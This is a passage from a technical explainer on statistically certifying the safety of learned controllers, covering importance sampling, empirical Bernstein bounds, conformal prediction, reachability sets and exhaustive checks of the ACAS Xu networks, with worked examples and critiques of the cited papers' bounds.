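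The environment can also shift. Watson and colleagues' other test case is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. It estimates the heading correctly for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. When at least 90% of starts are on the centre line and facing along it, the worst-case probability of straying too far is 0.030 over two bright periods and 0.551 over two dark ones. An analysis that pools the images gives 0.307, which is about ten times too high for the bright periods and far too low for the dark ones.

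Watson and colleagues address conditions that change in an unknown order by looking for a restriction on the distribution of states that is preserved from one period to the next. If the distribution satisfies the restriction at the start of a period, the failure probability in that period must be at most ε, and the distribution of the surviving runs must satisfy the restriction again. If this holds under every condition, the failure probability over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever the order of the conditions. This addresses the problem that repeated one-step guarantees left the distribution unknown after the first step.

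The check applies, for example, to a system with two working states that have failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 per period. The restriction that neither state has a probability above 0.7 renews itself and gives ε = 0.7 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.17. Watson and colleagues state 0.15, which is too low. Over five periods, the limit on the probability of failure is 0.61, compared with 0.67 without any restriction. The true worst case is 0.57 for distributions that satisfy the restriction at the start.

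## How can rare unsafe starts be sampled without distorting the result?

Uniform sampling seldom hits the tent in the small example, so a verifier who suspects unsafe starts near x = 0.4 would rather draw most samples from there. But this changes the sampling distribution and therefore the claim. Importance sampling corrects for the change, so the verifier can sample from one distribution and make a claim about another.

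### Searching for failures and estimating a rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates falsification (the search for a failure) from estimating the failure probability. Falsification is an optimisation problem. The verifier scores each run, for example by its smallest distance to an obstacle, and an algorithm chooses new tests to lower the score until one fails.

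A counterexample found by search proves that at least one start is unsafe, and engineers can use it to repair the controller. But a single state in a continuous set has probability zero, so one counterexample is compatible with any violating fraction, including 0. Searching for longer may not help much. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored.

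In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show how far the failure rate found by a search can exceed the real one. They trained controllers to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and with randomly drawn starts the median controller fell about once in 110,000 runs. They then trained a second network to predict falls from the starting posture, using data from earlier versions of the controller, which fell more often. Before each test they drew a batch of starts and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. This method found a fall after a median of 33 runs. Reporting one fall in 33 runs, or 3%, as the failure rate would overstate it by a factor of more than 3,000.

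The same thing happens in the small example if half of 1,000 draws come from the tent and half from all of [0, 1]. About 501 of the draws are violations, so the raw violating fraction is about 50%, when the true fraction under the uniform distribution is 0.2%.

### Weighting the draws

The correction involves two distributions. The nominal distribution, with density m(x), is the one that the claim is about. The proposal, with density q(x), is the one from which the verifier actually draws. Let φ(x) be 1 if the start x is a violation and 0 otherwise. The procedure is:

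1. Draw N starts independently from q.
2. Check each start to find φ(x).
3. Give each start the weight w(x) = m(x) / q(x).
4. Average the products w(x) · φ(x) over all N draws, including the zeros.

A start that the proposal produces 250 times as often as the nominal distribution would gets a weight of 1/250. The expected value of each product is

∫ q(x) · (m(x) / q(x)) · φ(x) dx = ∫ m(x) · φ(x) dx = V,

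which is the violating fraction under the nominal distribution. The weighted average is therefore unbiased: over many repetitions of the procedure, it averages out at V. The proof requires q(x) to be positive wherever a violation has positive nominal density. If the proposal never draws from some part of the violating set, that part drops out of the integral and the average is too low.

The best possible proposal draws only violating starts, in proportion to their nominal density. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) proves that every weight then equals the violation probability V, so a single draw would give the right answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing V and the violating set, so practical methods try to approximate it.

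A bad approximation can produce enormous weights. The usual protection is a defensive mixture, which draws a share α of the starts from a targeted distribution r and the rest from the nominal one:

q(x) = (1 − α) · m(x) + α · r(x).

Since q(x) is at least (1 − α) · m(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If half the draws are targeted, the largest possible weight is 2. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the same mixture to estimate rare error rates of language models and credits it to Hesterberg (1995).

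To compute the weights, the verifier must also know the nominal density at every drawn start, which a log of past starts doesn't provide. Uesato and colleagues avoid this requirement in cases where drawing a start takes much less effort than running the machine. They draw many candidates from the nominal distribution, keep each one with a probability that rises with its predicted risk, and run the machine only from the starts they keep. The weight of a start is then the average probability of being kept, divided by that start's own probability of being kept.

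Importance sampling helps much less in estimating the failure rate in the small example. Each draw gives the outcome of one random run, and Uesato and colleagues show that the best proposal in this case is proportional to m(x) · √p(x). About 92% of the failures come from ordinary starts with p(x) = 0.01, so even the best proposal reduces the variance of the estimate by only about 6%.

### From a weighted average to a certified limit

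An unbiased average can still be too low in a particular sample, and the binomial bound doesn't apply to it because the products can take values other than 0 and 1. Dietrich and colleagues instead use an empirical Bernstein bound. They build on the version that Maurer and Pontil (2009) proved in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* for independent draws of a quantity between 0 and 1. It replaces the unknown variance with the sample variance, plus an allowance in case the sample variance is too small.

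The weighted products lie between 0 and W, where W = 1/(1 − α). Dividing them by W, applying the bound and multiplying back gives, with confidence 1 − β,

V ≤ Z̄ + √(2 · S² · ln(2/β) / N) + 7 · W · ln(2/β) / (3 · (N − 1)).

Here Z̄ is the average of the products and S² is their sample variance. (The theorem displayed by Dietrich and colleagues places the square root differently. The form above is the one at the end of their proof, and it agrees with Maurer and Pontil's original and with the restatement in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).)

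In the small example, suppose the nominal distribution is uniform on [0, 1]. The verifier takes half of the draws from it and the other half uniformly from the tent, between 0.399 and 0.401. The proposal density inside the tent is then 0.5 + 0.5 · 500 = 250.5, so each violation has a weight of 1/250.5, or about 0.004. About 50.1% of draws are violations, and 0.501 · 0.004 gives the correct fraction, 0.2%.

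With 1,000 draws and β = 0.05, the three terms of the bound are 0.0020, 0.0002 and 0.0172, so the certified limit is about 0.019. The binomial bound gave 0.006 for 1,000 uniform draws with the expected two violations. The table assumes that the number of violations in each row equals its expected value.

| Draws | Limit with half the draws aimed at the tent | Limit with uniform draws |
|---|---|---|
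| 1,000 | 0.0194 | 0.0063 |
| 10,000 | 0.0038 | 0.0029 |
| 100,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 |

The two limits cross at around 50,000 draws. The bound is loose for smaller samples because its last term depends on the largest weight that any start could have, which is 2, although every violation in the sample has a weight of only 0.004. Even a sample with no violations would give a limit of about 17.2/N, nearly six times the 3/N limit from the rule for clean samples.

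The variance of the weighted estimate is about 500 times smaller than that of the uniform one, so a paper could truthfully report that uniform sampling needs 500 times as many draws for the same precision. Yet at 1,000 draws, the weighted method gives a certified limit three times worse. To interpret a claimed speed-up, a reader needs to know whether it refers to the precision of the estimate or to the certified limit, and at what number of draws.

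### Cruise control and a quadrotor

Dietrich and colleagues apply this bound to "viable initial sets", sets of starts from which every run should satisfy the specification. Engineers usually compute such a set from a simplified model, so some of its starts may still fail in a more realistic simulator. They aim to certify how small the share of failing starts is.

The method first uses a Gaussian process to find the failure-prone region. This statistical model predicts the result at every untested start, with a margin of error that grows with distance from tested starts. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a plain-language account of the work by the assurance company DNV, explains that the procedure chooses new tests near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe starts, where results are most informative, and updates the model after each one. The predicted failure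 region is then used as the targeted part of a defensive mixture, and the bound is calculated from fresh draws from that mixture.

In the first experiment, a car follows another car that brakes, and a run fails if they collide within 10 seconds. Dietrich and colleagues computed the candidate set for typical hard braking, then lowered the deceleration to 3 m/s² to imitate an error in the model. The failures lay in a small region near the edge of the set. With a uniform nominal distribution, the failing share was 0.00845 in 100 million plain simulations.

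The weighted method converged on this value quickly, while the binomial limit varied a lot from sample to sample. Ten times as many draws reduced the weighted method's error by a factor of nearly ten, compared with about three for the binomial limit. The formula gives a factor of ten when its last term dominates. This is an advantage in the long run, but in the small example the weighted limit was still the higher of the two for the first 50,000 draws. The choice of α made almost no difference in this experiment.

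In the second, harder experiment, a simulated quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state must rise above 0.92 metres within the first second, stay above that height, and never exceed 1.5 metres during a 5-second run. The nominal distribution is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, cut off at ±0.05 for the angles and their rates and at ±0.34 for the other coordinates. The cut-offs are so narrow that the distribution is almost uniform.

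The Gaussian process missed some of the failures, so Dietrich and colleagues aimed only 15% of the draws at the predicted region. From a million draws, with β = 10⁻⁶, they obtained:

| Method | Failing share |
|---|---|
| Limit from weighted draws | 0.0138 |
| Limit from plain draws | 0.0143 |
| Estimate from 100 million plain draws | about 0.0137 |

The weighted limit is closer to the estimate, but for someone deciding whether to fly the quadrotor, 1.38% and 1.43% are practically the same. With 85% of draws still nominal, even a perfect target region would raise the share of failing draws only to about 16%. (By the formula above, a perfect target would be expected to give a limit of about 0.0139, so the reported 0.0138 looks slightly lucky, though rounding could also account for it.)

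A fair comparison should also include the simulations used for the search. Renganathan and Booth criticise two-stage methods because the computationally demanding simulations that train the predictive model don't count towards the estimate, and most of them usually fall outside the failure region. Their own method uses every simulation for both purposes, and they aim for accurate estimates from hundreds of simulations instead of thousands. However, reusing adaptively chosen draws leads to a weaker guarantee. They prove that their estimate converges to the true value as the number of simulations grows, which is weaker than a bound with stated confidence after a fixed number of draws.

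### Failure regions that nobody aimed at

A targeted proposal favours regions where the verifier already suspects failures. If there is a second failure region, the weighted average may be far too low and still look very precise. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen when a disturbance X follows the standard bell curve and the system fails if X is at least γ or at most −kγ. The verifier knows only about the first region and draws samples from a bell curve centred on γ.

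When γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the unknown region begins at −3. The true failure probability is 0.00138, almost all of it from the unknown region, but the estimate settles near 0.00003, about 44 times too low. It is still unbiased, because a draw below −3 would have a weight of at least 485 million. Such a draw occurs about once in 780 billion, so in practice none appears in the sample.

Corso and colleagues recommend watching for large weights as a sign of a poor proposal. This works if the large weights appear in the sample. In the example from Arief and colleagues, they almost certainly don't, and the observed relative error stays small, so none of the usual checks reveals a problem.

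A defensive mixture prevents the worst of this, but its draws can still miss a violating region. Suppose the small example has a second tent of the same size at x = 0.7, which the verifier doesn't know about. The true violating fraction is then 0.4%. Each draw from the mixture lands in the second tent with probability 0.001, so 1,000 draws all miss it in 37% of repetitions. In those repetitions the estimate is about 0.2%, and a conventional margin based on the observed spread would give an upper limit of 0.21%, which is too low. The empirical Bernstein limit of 1.9% still holds because its large last term, which looked wasteful with only one tent, allows for unseen violations.

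The search for the target can also miss regions. Renganathan and Booth note that an earlier method based on Gaussian processes may overlook isolated failure regions if its first test points are not diverse enough. Their own method keeps mixing in nominal draws, which guarantees that it will eventually sample everywhere, though this may take a very long time. In the humanoid study, Uesato and colleagues assume that the final controller fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed, and they acknowledge that their approach is insufficient where this is false.

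Arief and colleagues propose a method for systems in which more extreme conditions are always worse. For example, if a car crashes at some combination of closing speed and slipperiness, it also crashes when either is higher. Under that assumption, a verifier can use samples to learn a region that is certain to contain every failure, then estimate the probability of that region. The estimate may be too high because the region can also include safe states, but it won't omit a failure region. The assumption does not hold for a learned controller with a tent-shaped spike in its output in the middle of its operating range, because the controller can fail there and still be safe under more extreme conditions.

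### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling also lets a verifier use a suspected region, but without weights. It divides the initial set into regions, called strata, whose nominal probabilities are known, and samples each one separately. The overall violating fraction is the sum of each stratum's probability times its own violating fraction. To bound this sum, the verifier applies the binomial bound to the violating fraction in each sampled stratum, dividing β among those strata.

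In the small example, let one stratum be the interval from 0.399 to 0.401, which the verifier found in an earlier search and which has a nominal probability of 0.2%. The simplest choice is to count the whole stratum as violating and take all 1,000 draws from the rest of [0, 1]. If none of those draws is a violation, the binomial bound limits the violating fraction of the rest to 0.30%, and the total violation probability is at most 0.002 + 0.998 · 0.0030, or 0.50%. This bound is lower than the 0.63% from uniform draws and much lower than the 1.9% from weighted draws.

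The limit is valid even if the search was wrong about the suspected interval, as long as the verifier fixed the strata before drawing. With the unknown second tent at 0.7, the 1,000 outside draws would contain about two violations, and the limit would rise to about 0.83%, above the true 0.4%. The method works less well when the suspected region is large and mostly safe, because counting all of it as violating is too pessimistic, so the verifier has to sample inside it as well. In many dimensions, the region's nominal probability may also be hard to calculate.

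## What does a safe set learned from samples guarantee?

Some methods learn from data which initial states are safe and propose a set of them, rather than assessing a given set. The engineer then lets the machine start only in the proposed set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the control-theory definition of a safe set, in which every state is safe. A set learned from samples usually has a weaker guarantee, which covers only most of its states or the next start drawn from it.

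Many of these sets come from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which gives each initial state a value equal to the smallest distance to danger along the run under the best possible control. The initial states with positive values form the safe set. The standard method computes this value on a grid over the state space, which becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions. The DeepReach tool instead trains a neural network to approximate the value, and the network also supplies a controller. Where the network is wrong, an unsafe initial state may get a positive value.

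### Shrinking the set after each failure

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct such a set as follows:

1. Draw N starts uniformly from the proposed set and simulate a run from each.
2. If any run fails, find the failing start with the highest learned value.
3. Remove every start whose value is no higher than that.
4. Draw N new starts from the smaller set, and repeat until no run fails.

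The experiments used ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, for which the simple scenario formula gives N = 75,683. The rule for clean samples requires only 36,823. The procedure stopped after three or four rounds. In a nine-coordinate problem where three cars must avoid each other, the set lost 26% of its volume.

The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − β, at most 0.1% of the set's volume is unsafe. Lin and Bansal drew a million more starts from each of several final sets and found between 3 and 32 failures per million. These rates are far below the guaranteed limit of 1,000 per million, but the failures show that the sets do contain unsafe starts under the learned controller.

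One badly misjudged start can greatly shrink the safe set. Suppose a network scores each start in the small example by its distance from 0.7, where it wrongly predicts the danger to be, and a start fails if its bound exceeds 0.03. In 55% of repetitions, the first 299 draws miss the tent and the verifier keeps all of [0, 1]. In the rest, the draws include a failure near x = 0.4, which has a score of about 0.3. The verifier then has to remove every start with that score or lower, which leaves only about 40% of the interval.

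### Keeping a set with some failures

A second paper by Lin and Bansal, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), allows failures in the sample. They draw N starts from a proposed set, count the k unsafe runs and solve the binomial equation for the limit ε. If ε is too high, they can raise the value that a start needs to be included and test the smaller set. In the small example, a verifier who finds one failure among 299 draws could keep the whole interval, with a limit of about 1.6%.

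For the three cars, accepting failures increased the volume of the set from 0.56 to 0.81, while the certified safe share fell from 99.999% to 99.974%. The permitted unsafe share is therefore 26 times as large, which matters to an operator who makes millions of runs, although Lin and Bansal call the decrease in safety small. The samples are very large. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, which limits the unsafe share to 0.021% at 90% confidence and about 0.027% at β = 10⁻¹⁶.

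They also retrained the network on simulated results, penalising it mainly for overestimating the safety of initial states. The table gives the largest volumes they could certify with ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

| System | Volume before retraining | Volume after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars, nine coordinates | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing, six coordinates | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

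The last row contains a zero because the first network ranked the starts so badly that no cut-off separated enough safe ones from the unsafe ones. The zero doesn't mean that every start was unsafe.

### Conformal prediction

Lin and Bansal derive the same limit a second time from conformal prediction, a method that machine-learning researchers use to put error margins on predictions. In the "split" version, the verifier keeps the data for calibration separate from the training data:

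1. Choose a score that is high when something goes wrong, such as the certified bound b(x).
2. Choose an error rate η.
3. Compute the scores of K new draws and sort them.
4. Take the score with rank (K + 1)(1 − η), rounded up, as the threshold.

The next draw then exceeds the threshold with probability at most η. With K = 99 and η = 0.01, the threshold is the largest of the 99 scores. The next draw is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it exceeds all 99 scores with probability 1%, or less if there are ties.

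The probability in this guarantee is taken over both the calibration draws and one future random start. For a particular threshold, the share of starts that score above it may be more than 1%. If the score has a continuous distribution, this happens in 0.99⁹⁹ = 37% of repetitions of the calibration. An engineer who will use the same threshold for thousands of runs needs a limit on this share that holds with a stated confidence. Limiting it to 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 draws, the same number as for the largest bound in a sample.

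In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) found a mistake in the conformal derivation. The verifier has to choose the error rate before drawing the samples, but Lin and Bansal set it to (k + 1)/(N + 1) after counting the failures. Dietrich and colleagues correct this by dividing β among all possible values of k. For the sample with 731 failures, the correction would raise the limit at β = 10⁻¹⁶ from about 0.027% to 0.028%.

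The original limit is still correct if the proposed set is fixed before the draws. Each draw then either passes or fails, so the binomial bound applies directly. Dietrich and colleagues call this the holdout method and recommend it for tight limits. In their test on a chaotic oscillator with 1,500 draws, it gave an average limit of 2.26%, compared with 2.80% for the corrected conformal method.

Dietrich and colleagues work with forward reachable sets, which contain the states a machine may reach later in the run. A conformal guarantee is easy to misread here too. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a set can contain the next outcome with the required probability and still differ greatly from the full reachable set. If the required probability is 99%, the remaining 1% of outcomes may lie far outside the set, possibly inside an obstacle.

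### Reusing a sample and trying again

A verifier who adjusts a set until all the sampled starts left in it pass has shown very little about the set's safety. Suppose a machine fails from 5% of starts. Among 1,000 draws, about 50 fail. The verifier removes a tiny interval around each of them from the set, and the sample no longer contains a failure. The binomial bound with N = 1,000 and k = 0 would then give a limit of 0.3%, but about 5% of the set is still unsafe.

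A fresh sample solves this, since the set is fixed before the new draws. If the fresh sample also fails, and the verifier adjusts the set and draws again, each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. In each attempt, a set whose violating fraction exceeds ε passes with probability at most β. Over M attempts, the probability of any such false pass is at most Mβ, so the confidence is 1 − Mβ.

With β = 0.05 and up to ten attempts, the guaranteed confidence is only 50%. The true confidence could be as low as 60%, if all ten sets were just over the limit. To keep 95% overall, the verifier can use β = 0.005 for each attempt, which for ε = 0.01 raises the sample size from 299 to 528. If the number of attempts isn't fixed in advance, the verifier can use β = 0.025 for the first attempt and halve it for each later one. The first attempt then takes 368 draws, and each later one takes about 69 more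 than the one before.

Lin and Bansal's proof for the shrinking procedure covers only the last batch. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, correcting for four rounds raises the error probability to 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is still negligible. Their choice of a cut-off in the second paper also matters little, because even a million cut-offs listed in advance would raise the error probability only to 10⁻¹⁰.

The verifier can also keep the old sample and use a theorem that accounts for the reuse. The Pick-to-Learn algorithm has such a guarantee, which depends on how many of the samples affected the result. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) extends it to samples that the verifier chooses adaptively, which guarantees for independent draws don't cover.

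### A global certificate and local balls

Repeated attempts matter more when β is larger and the checks run while the machine is moving. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) tests such a system in a simulated race between two drones. The state has 12 coordinates, three for position and three for velocity for each drone. One drone must overtake the other and reach a gate first while avoiding the other's downward airflow. A learned controller flies the overtaking drone wherever a certificate supports this. Elsewhere, a planner simulates many possible action sequences and steers the drone back towards a certified region.

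The global certificate depends on how far apart runs from nearby starting states drift. Smith and colleagues draw 158 pairs of starting states that are close together. They fly the learned controller from the first state in each pair and replay the same actions from the second. At each of 30 time steps, they record the largest distance between the two runs in any pair. To certify a starting state, they simulate a run from it, subtract the most that the recorded distances could change its safety margins, and check that the run still reaches the target safely.

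With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, their theorem limits the probability that a random pair has a certified first start and an unsafe second one. This is a joint event, and a limit on it is weaker than a limit within the certified set:

P(unsafe | certified) = P(unsafe and certified) / P(certified) ≤ ε / P(certified).

With the actual ε of 0.1, a certified set that holds 10% of the sampling distribution could be entirely unsafe. If the set held half of the distribution, at most 20% of it could be unsafe. Lowering ε to 0.05 would mean that up to half of the smaller set could be unsafe. A reader therefore needs to know how much of the distribution the certified set holds. Sampling new initial states inside the set and counting failures would bound the unsafe fraction directly.

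The proof has another gap. Smith and colleagues bound the distance separately at each time step, each time with an error of ε, and then assume that all the bounds hold together with the same ε. But a run fails if it exceeds the recorded distance at any step, and different runs may do so at different steps, so the total error can be larger than ε. Adding the errors over 30 steps gives 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

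Treating the 30 distances as 30 unknowns in a single scenario problem can repair the approach. The exact sum then gives a joint limit of about 30% for 158 pairs, and about 490 pairs would be enough to lower it to 10%. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) avoids the problem by giving each whole run a single score, so one threshold covers all the time steps. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) likewise moves from bounds at single steps to a bound for the whole series before claiming safety.

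Replaying the actions also limits what the certificate implies. If the replay succeeds, a good sequence of actions exists for the second start, but the learned controller that flies the drone may choose different actions there.

Outside the global region, the drone searches for a local certificate. It centres a ball on the nearest boundary point of the region, samples 158 initial states inside the ball and simulates the learned controller from each. If any run fails, it shrinks the ball until the failure nearest the centre lies on its edge, then samples a new batch. When a batch has no failures, the drone treats the learned controller as safe inside the ball.

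This guarantee concerns a fraction of the ball, so it avoids the problem with joint events. Smith and colleagues claim that at most 10% of the ball is unsafe, and by the rule for clean samples, 158 draws would support a tighter bound of 4.3%. But the unsafe 10% may again form one wide block. If the ball extends in all 12 coordinates, a smaller ball with the same centre and 83% of the radius holds only about 10% of the volume.

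Smith and colleagues acknowledge the repeated attempts in a remark, where they treat the earlier batches as construction and only the last one as verification. They leave a guarantee for the full procedure to future work. For a single ball, the union bound gives such a guarantee with confidence 1 − Mβ. But the drone computes many balls during a flight. In their timing test of 50 runs totaling 1,423 steps, local refinement was active in 47% of steps, or about 13 times per run. With up to five attempts each time, the probability of at least one false certificate in a run could reach about 7%.

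From 500 sampled starts, the combined system reached the gate safely and first more often than any of the alternatives, which included the planner alone and the learned controller alone. This is good evidence that switching between the two helps. It doesn't test the certificates, because a success may come from the fallback planner, which was active in 38% of steps in the timing test and has no safety guarantee. (Each decision also took 126 milliseconds on average, although the drone is supposed to make one every 100.)

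Smith and colleagues note that their limits apply to the distributions used for verification, not to the states the drone encounters in flight. Each success rate estimates the chance that a new random start from the tested region will succeed, with a margin of error of up to 4.4 percentage points for 500 starts.

### Boxes of network inputs

A limit for a whole set can hold even if all the unsafe starts lie in one place. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) applies the guarantee to many small boxes instead. Its method, ε-ProVe, draws 3,500 inputs from a box and computes the network's output for each. If every output meets the requirement, the method lists the box as safe. If every output violates it, the method discards the box. If the results are mixed, it halves the box and tests both parts, down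 to a minimum size.

With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of each listed box violates the requirement. Because this limit holds for each box separately, it still applies to inputs from the listed boxes when the network receives far more inputs from some boxes than from others, as long as the inputs are spread evenly within each box.

Marzari and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks, among others. For one of these, the method took 27 seconds to list 2,462 boxes as safe, and together they covered 97.47% of the tested region. An estimate from a million random samples put the safe share of the region at 99.25% but didn't show where the safe inputs are. For another network, the method listed the entire region as a single safe box, and a formal verifier confirmed that the region contained no violation.

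Marzari and colleagues correct for repeated attempts by adjusting the sample size for the number of boxes that the method lists. But any box that it tests can pass by luck, including those it would otherwise have cut up or discarded. A box with more than 0.5% violations passes with probability at most 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, so the stated confidence holds for up to about 41,600 tested boxes. That limit is well above what is needed if the method tests a few times as many boxes as it lists.

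The boxes contain inputs for a single decision of the network. An aircraft that starts in a listed box gets acceptable advice at that moment, but the guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the encounter, which Clavière and colleagues analysed for the same networks.

### Certificates fitted to sampled runs

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) consider whole runs in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*. A barrier certificate is a function that is zero or negative at every start, positive at every unsafe state, and rises too slowly along a run to go from its value at a start to its value at an unsafe state within the horizon. If it is proved to rise slowly enough along every run, every start is safe. Rickard and colleagues don't know the equations of motion, so they train a neural network to satisfy this condition on runs from randomly drawn starts.

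With confidence 1 − β, a run from a new random start breaks the certificate's conditions with probability at most ε. A run that meets the conditions is safe, so the probability of an unsafe run is also at most ε. This doesn't guarantee that a run from any particular start is safe.

Rickard and colleagues use every run both for training and for the guarantee. As with Pick-to-Learn, the limit depends on how many runs shaped the certificate. For a jet engine model with two coordinates, 1,000 runs gave an average ε of 1.49% at 99% confidence. An earlier method needed 257,149 samples for the same model, but its guarantee covers every start. For a system with four coordinates, the earlier method would need at least 10¹⁹ samples, while Rickard and colleagues obtained a limit of 21% from 100 runs.

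Splitting the runs between training and testing can give a lower limit than reusing them all for both. If the verifier trained on 500 of the jet-engine runs and tested on the other 500, the limit would be 0.92% with no violations in the test and about 1.3% with one, both below the 1.49% from reuse. Reuse is better when the certificate needs all the runs for training, or when a certificate trained on only 500 would have more than one violation in the test.

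## When can finitely many checks cover every initial state?

A certificate fitted to sampled runs leaves a small share of initial states unprotected, and nobody knows which ones. To make a claim about every initial state, a verifier needs a reason why an unchecked state can't be much worse than the checked ones. That reason has to come from the machine's equations or an assumption about them, because samples alone don't limit the values p can take between them.

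### Covering the set with cells

If the cells cover X0, the worst case is no higher than the largest cell bound. Keeping the bounds low over a long run is difficult, and in 2020 MOSAIC reached only seven steps.

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, reached 40 steps of one second each. Their networks advise an aircraft to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The state has four continuous coordinates: the height difference, the two vertical speeds and the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. A run fails if they are then also within 100 feet vertically. Both aircraft accelerate at random, and after an advisory to climb or descend, the aircraft accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. The method works as follows:

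1. Start with one cell that contains every state, and use a network-verification tool to find all the advisories that the network could give there.
2. If there is more than one, split the cell and repeat, down to a minimum size.
3. Work backwards in time from the failed states. Each cell gets the bound for its worst possible advisory, on the assumption that every random outcome leads to the worst cell within reach.
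4. Split any cell whose possible next cells have very different bounds.

Katz and colleagues first tested the steps with the other aircraft descending at a fixed 90 feet per second. The last column is the largest bound over all cells with 40 seconds to go.

| Splitting | Cells | Seconds | Largest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 only | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Step 4, when next bounds differ by over 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
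| Step 4, over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Step 4, over 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| Also where the possible advisories differ in risk | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

The networks and the aircraft are the same in every row, so the bound of 1.0 in the first two rows comes entirely from coarse cells. A paper that stopped refining the cells at the second row would have had no informative bound to report.

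With all four coordinates free, the analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores and showed that the model's collision probability is at most 6.05% from every state with 40 seconds to go. In the cell with this largest bound, both aircraft are descending fast, with the other one about 660 feet below. An engineer can simulate runs from that cell to estimate how far the bound exceeds the model's actual collision probability there.

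In the worst case, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Katz and colleagues avoid much of this growth because their networks give the same advisory over large regions, which don't need to be split. In the simpler test, their final partition has about 5% as many cells as a uniform partition would need. They don't expect the method to work for controllers that read camera images, where every pixel is a coordinate.

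### An exhaustive search against 150 million simulations

Clavière and colleagues proved the ACAS Xu networks safe in 90.3% of encounters at one pair of speeds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to cover every speed the networks were designed for, up to 1,200 feet per second for each aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight.

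Before each decision, the positions, speeds and headings are rounded to a grid, so the network has finitely many possible inputs and can be run on each one. The analysis then divided all the collision states into 1,267,200 pieces and traced each piece backwards, second by second, keeping only the earlier states from which the network's advice leads into it. If a trace reaches the edge of the system's range, about 60,760 feet, some encounter ends in a collision. If no trace does, the rounded system is safe from every start.

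The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the first collisions it found also happened in the original system without rounding. In one, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back.

Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 150 million with the altitude difference changing. Collisions occurred in about one run in 88,000 in the first set and one in 21 million in the second.

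| | Fastest own aircraft in a simulated collision | Fastest found by the backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Changing altitude | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

The simulations gave a sound estimate of the collision rate under uniform sampling, but an operator of fast aircraft would have wrongly concluded from them that only slow aircraft are at risk. (The paper describes the simulated collisions as having a slow intruder and a fast own aircraft. Its averages, 998 and 133 feet per second, show the opposite.)

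Bak and Tran proved safety for own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which took 3.7 million pieces and 32 minutes. The proof applies only to the rounded system, so an operator relying on it has to fly with the rounding switched on. It also checks the separation only once per second, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot collision circle between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets would extend the analysis to continuous time.

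With their method, the number of pieces grows quickly with each extra coordinate. When both speeds are fixed, a grid of 250 feet and 1.5 degrees gives 38,400 pieces. Letting both speeds vary over their full ranges, in slices of 50 feet per second, multiplies this by 22 · 24, for a total of about 20 million.

### Extending point bounds to their neighbours

A verifier who has only point bounds can cover the gaps with a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

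|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L · (distance from x to y)

for all starts x and y. Let r be the largest distance from any start in X0 to the nearest checked start. Every start x then has a checked start xᵢ within r, so p(x) ≤ p(xᵢ) + L · r ≤ b(xᵢ) + L · r. Taking the largest value on the right gives

worst case ≤ largest sampled bound + L · r.

In effect, L turns each point bound into a cell bound.

The tent in the small example rises by 0.89 over a distance of 0.001, so L = 890. The grid of 500 starts that missed the tent had r = 0.001 and a bound of 0.03 at every start. If L is known, the same 500 checks prove that the worst case is at most 0.03 + 890 · 0.001 = 0.92, so the verifier still gets a correct warning.

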